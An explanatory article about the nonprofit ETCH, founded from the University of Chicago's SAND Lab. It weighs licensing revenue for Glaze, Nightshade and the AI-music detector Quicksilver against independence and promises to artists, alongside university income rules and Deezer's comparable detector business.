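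Zhao and Zheng founded ETCH as an offshoot of the SAND Lab's research, and Zhao is its president. According to the University of Chicago, it is a 501(c)(3) public charity, so donors can generally deduct their gifts under US tax law. Its board members and advisers come from computer science, law, medicine and the business school at the university. ETCH has a wider purpose than the Glaze Project. It funds research on ethical technology, works with creators, and turns research findings into practical advice for them.

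The Glaze Project announced ETCH on 25 December 2025 in a year-end message thanking artists. It launched ETCH publicly in the week of 24 April 2026, along with a program called Quicksilver. The university gives 2026 as the launch year, presumably counting from the public launch.

Quicksilver is a browser extension and Mac app that checks whether a song came from Suno or Udio, two AI music generators. It analyses 30 seconds of sound on the listener's own computer for inaudible traces left by the generators. Stanley Wu, the doctoral student with the NSF fellowship, led the work, using a method that the French streaming company Deezer had published. In the Chrome Web Store's *Quicksilver* (2026) listing, the developer gives a detection rate of 98% and says the tool wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human songs. It caught all three well-known AI songs that Lovelace tried, but that test included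 no human songs, so it didn't measure false positives.

Quicksilver's Chrome extension had 262 users in the store listing from April and 464 in Extension Auditor's *Quicksilver Chrome extension security report*, which covers the September update. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* gives a combined 13 million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade. If companies are approaching Zhao, it is probably because of these older tools.

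ETCH has no visible legal or financial role in those older tools. In September 2026, visitors to the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* home page could still download Glaze from the university's site, and the page did not mention ETCH. Even Quicksilver's ownership is unclear. Lovelace calls it ETCH's first product, UChicago News credits the SAND Lab "alongside" ETCH, and the Chrome listing is in Wu's own developer account, which doesn't establish who owns the program.

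### What Zhao said about licensing

Zhao told Lovelace in April 2026 that he was "interested in licensing revenue" to help pay for ETCH's work. The tools would always be free for "individual creatives", he said, but companies needed help too. Several had asked about licensing, he said, and "we are exploring potential relationships". He did not name a company, a price or a tool. No signed licence is publicly known, and it is unclear whether one would cover Glaze and Nightshade or only newer programs such as Quicksilver.

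The Glaze Project's older wording is that Glaze is "free for anyone to use", which includes film studios. In his newer wording, Zhao promises free tools only to "individual creatives", but he says they will "always" be free, while the older wording describes only the present.

The two statements are compatible if ETCH keeps the ordinary download free for everyone and charges companies for extras, such as technical support, bulk processing or permission to build Glaze into their own products. They conflict if companies have to start paying for what they can now download for free.

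Some early coverage suggests that companies may never have had that right. TechRadar's *This free app stops AI stealing your art style* described Glaze as free "for non-commercial use". TechCrunch called it a "free (non-commercial) app", which could equally describe its makers rather than its permitted uses. Thacker (2023), in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*, noted that Glaze came with a custom user licence, whose terms are more authoritative than either outlet's summary.

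Zhao's line between individuals and companies suits artists better than the usual academic line between non-commercial and commercial use. According to the University of California, San Francisco, its molecule-viewing program ChimeraX is free for non-commercial use, but commercial users need a separate licence priced by the number of users. Under that rule, an illustrator who used Glaze on commissioned work might have to pay. Zhao's rule spares the illustrator, but ETCH would have to decide how large a company can be before the exemption ends. Two illustrators who form a company to share a studio are presumably still individual creatives, and a games company with 300 employees is not.

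### Nonprofit and noncommercial

A noncommercial project has no sales, no subscriptions and no investors who expect a return. A nonprofit can sell things, as many museums and university presses do, but it can't distribute a surplus to owners. If ETCH earned $200,000 from licences and spent $150,000, it would have to keep the other $50,000 for its charitable purposes, whereas a company could pay it to shareholders. ETCH could still pay its staff reasonable salaries.

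ETCH could sell licences and remain a nonprofit, but its work would no longer be entirely noncommercial. Zhao has not contradicted himself, since his stated objection is to profit. Still, an artist who had read that there was "no business model" could fairly see a paid licence as a change.

How much it would matter depends on the customer. The Glaze Project has already worked with Cara, a portfolio and social site for artists, to give them access to Glaze, according to Arts Help. Suppose an art platform wanted to treat every picture artists uploaded. At the rates assumed earlier for WebGlaze (five minutes a picture, on hardware that costs $1 an hour), a platform with 500,000 uploads a month would need about $42,000 of computing a month. The lab can't cover that, so it is reasonable to ask the platform to pay. Artists would then no longer need a graphics card or an invitation. But the platform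 might charge its members $5 a month for protection, and artists would be paying even though ETCH had kept the literal terms of its promise. A licence could prevent this by requiring the platform to offer the feature free.

Charging a film studio to protect its character designs with Glaze would take nothing away from independent artists, since the studio would be paying for its own benefit. Nightshade is different because every treated picture adds to the risk for companies that scrape art. Studio pictures circulate widely, so if a fee deterred studios from using Nightshade, artists would lose some protection too. ETCH would also have to decide which studios to accept. The Glaze Project refuses WebGlaze accounts to artists who use generative AI, so it would be odd to sell a licence to a studio that uses it.

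An AI company that wants the research is the hardest customer to justify. It can already read the published papers for free, so it would be paying for the code or the researchers' help. It might use them to recognise treated pictures and leave them out of training, which would respect the artists' wishes, but it could also use them to strip the protection off. The team keeps the code closed to make such attacks harder, and a small charity would have trouble checking what a licensee did inside its own training system. Licensing Quicksilver carries a similar risk, since a company that makes music generators could use the detector to train its next model to avoid detection. An AI company's fee might pay for a good deal of work on behalf of artists, but ETCH would be selling the code or help that artists most need it to withhold.

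### Who would receive the money

The University of Chicago probably owns Glaze or has a claim to it, because one of its labs built the program with federal grants, so ETCH can't simply license it and keep the fee. The university's policy on licence income covers copyrighted work to which it asserts ownership. It also covers other property that employees and students create with substantial help from its facilities or from funds it administers, if they have assigned their rights or are required to (University of Chicago, 2025). If the university does have rights to Glaze, a company that wanted the program would normally deal with its Polsky Center for Entrepreneurship and Innovation.

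The university offers two ways to divide income from software that has no patent or patent application. If $100,000 remained after expenses, the shares under a new licence would be as follows.

| Recipient | Default division | Division in favour of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The people who created the software | $30,000 | $0 |
| Their laboratory | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| The Polsky Center, in some years shared with the academic division | $60,000 | $15,000, all to the centre |

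The creators' 30% applies to agreements signed since July 2025 and drops to 25% once an agreement has brought in $3 million. By default they divide it equally. The people who wrote Glaze could therefore make money from it, which would be hard to reconcile with Zhao's stated lack of interest in profit.

The division in favour of the lab avoids that problem. It applies only to the first $500,000 of revenue, and everyone entitled to a personal share must agree in writing before the first payment arrives. With no expenses to deduct, the lab would receive up to $425,000, enough to pay a stipend like Wu's for more than eleven years. This arrangement does not involve ETCH, and it may be the most useful one available for artists who depend on Glaze.

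ETCH could still get money from Glaze in other ways. The creators could donate their personal shares to ETCH, or the university could license the program to ETCH and let it sublicense Glaze to companies. The university may also make exceptions to its policy in some circumstances. Nightshade would be harder to license because it also includes packages with non-commercial licences. It would be simpler for ETCH to license software that its own staff had written outside the university, so a first deal is more likely to involve newer tools than Glaze. Quicksilver may not qualify because the lab helped make it.

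### Deezer's free and paid detectors

Deezer already runs its music detector in roughly the way Zhao has in mind, selling licences to organisations and giving individuals a free version. It began licensing the technology in January 2026, first to Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, and named the Hungarian performers' rights body EJI as a licensee in March, according to Music Business Worldwide. On 11 June it released a free detector that listeners can use on songs from any platform.

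But Deezer had a use for its detector before anyone licensed it. In April 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, 44% of new uploads. It judged 85% of the streams of AI songs to be fraudulent and stopped paying for those streams, Lovelace reported. Deezer would therefore have a reason to maintain the detector even if every licensee left. ETCH has no streaming service to protect, and if it relied on licence fees to hire people, it would need the fees to continue.

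Deezer would also be a competitor, since Quicksilver uses Deezer's published method and companies could go to Deezer for it instead. Some streaming services might rather buy from a charity than from a rival, but private firms also offer independence. RTM Audio, founded by sound engineers and a music lawyer, presents its detector as independent of any label or platform and issues a signed certificate with each verdict.

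Companies would also expect more than listeners do. Deezer's figures imply that it receives about 95,000 tracks a day that are not fully AI-generated. At Quicksilver's stated maximum error rate, a service of that size would wrongly flag up to 19 of them each day. Music Business Worldwide describes a 2025 study by Cros Vila and colleagues in which one commercial detector flagged 4.7% of human tracks. At that rate, the service would wrongly flag almost 4,500 a day. A listener can ignore a wrong result, but a distributor may block the release, as Believe and its TuneCore service have done automatically since April with tracks from unlicensed AI platforms. Even with 19 mistakes a day, someone would have to handle complaints from musicians, and a client would probably want ETCH to help, so some of the licence income would go on supporting clients.

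### Paying clients and independence

The case for charging companies follows fairly directly from Zhao's original reasons for making the tools free. Artists often earn very little, and charging a studio takes no money from them. The fees could also pay for maintenance, which research grants do not reliably cover. If two engineers cost ETCH $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, six licences at $50,000 would pay for them. Refusing this income would keep the project noncommercial, but the software might stop being updated.

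The objection to licensing is that clients affect what an organisation works on. A studio paying $50,000 might want large batches processed faster, while an artist with an old laptop needs a version that runs on it, and only the studio can threaten to cancel. A law that made music generators label their songs reliably would help musicians but hurt ETCH's sales of a detector.

Quicksilver is a more specific example. The SAND Lab found that close to half of weekly music releases are now AI-generated and that most platforms do not tell listeners which ones. The platforms it criticised are also natural customers for a detector. ETCH wants creators to trust its advice. If a service supplied half its budget, ETCH might well still publish an unflattering study of that service, but musicians would have more reason to wonder what it had left out.

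Grants bring dependence too, since an agency can decline to renew one. Much of the risk in licensing therefore depends on how the income is spread. If ETCH had six equal clients, it could lose one and keep five-sixths of its licence income. If a single client paid for one of the two engineers, that engineer could lose their job when the client left, and both ETCH and the client would know it. ETCH could limit the share that any one company contributes and publish its clients' names and what they pay. US charities' tax returns are public, but the smallest charities file only a brief notice without accounts, and a full return gives only total royalties, without naming the companies that paid them. Artists would therefore learn who the clients were only if ETCH or the clients told them.
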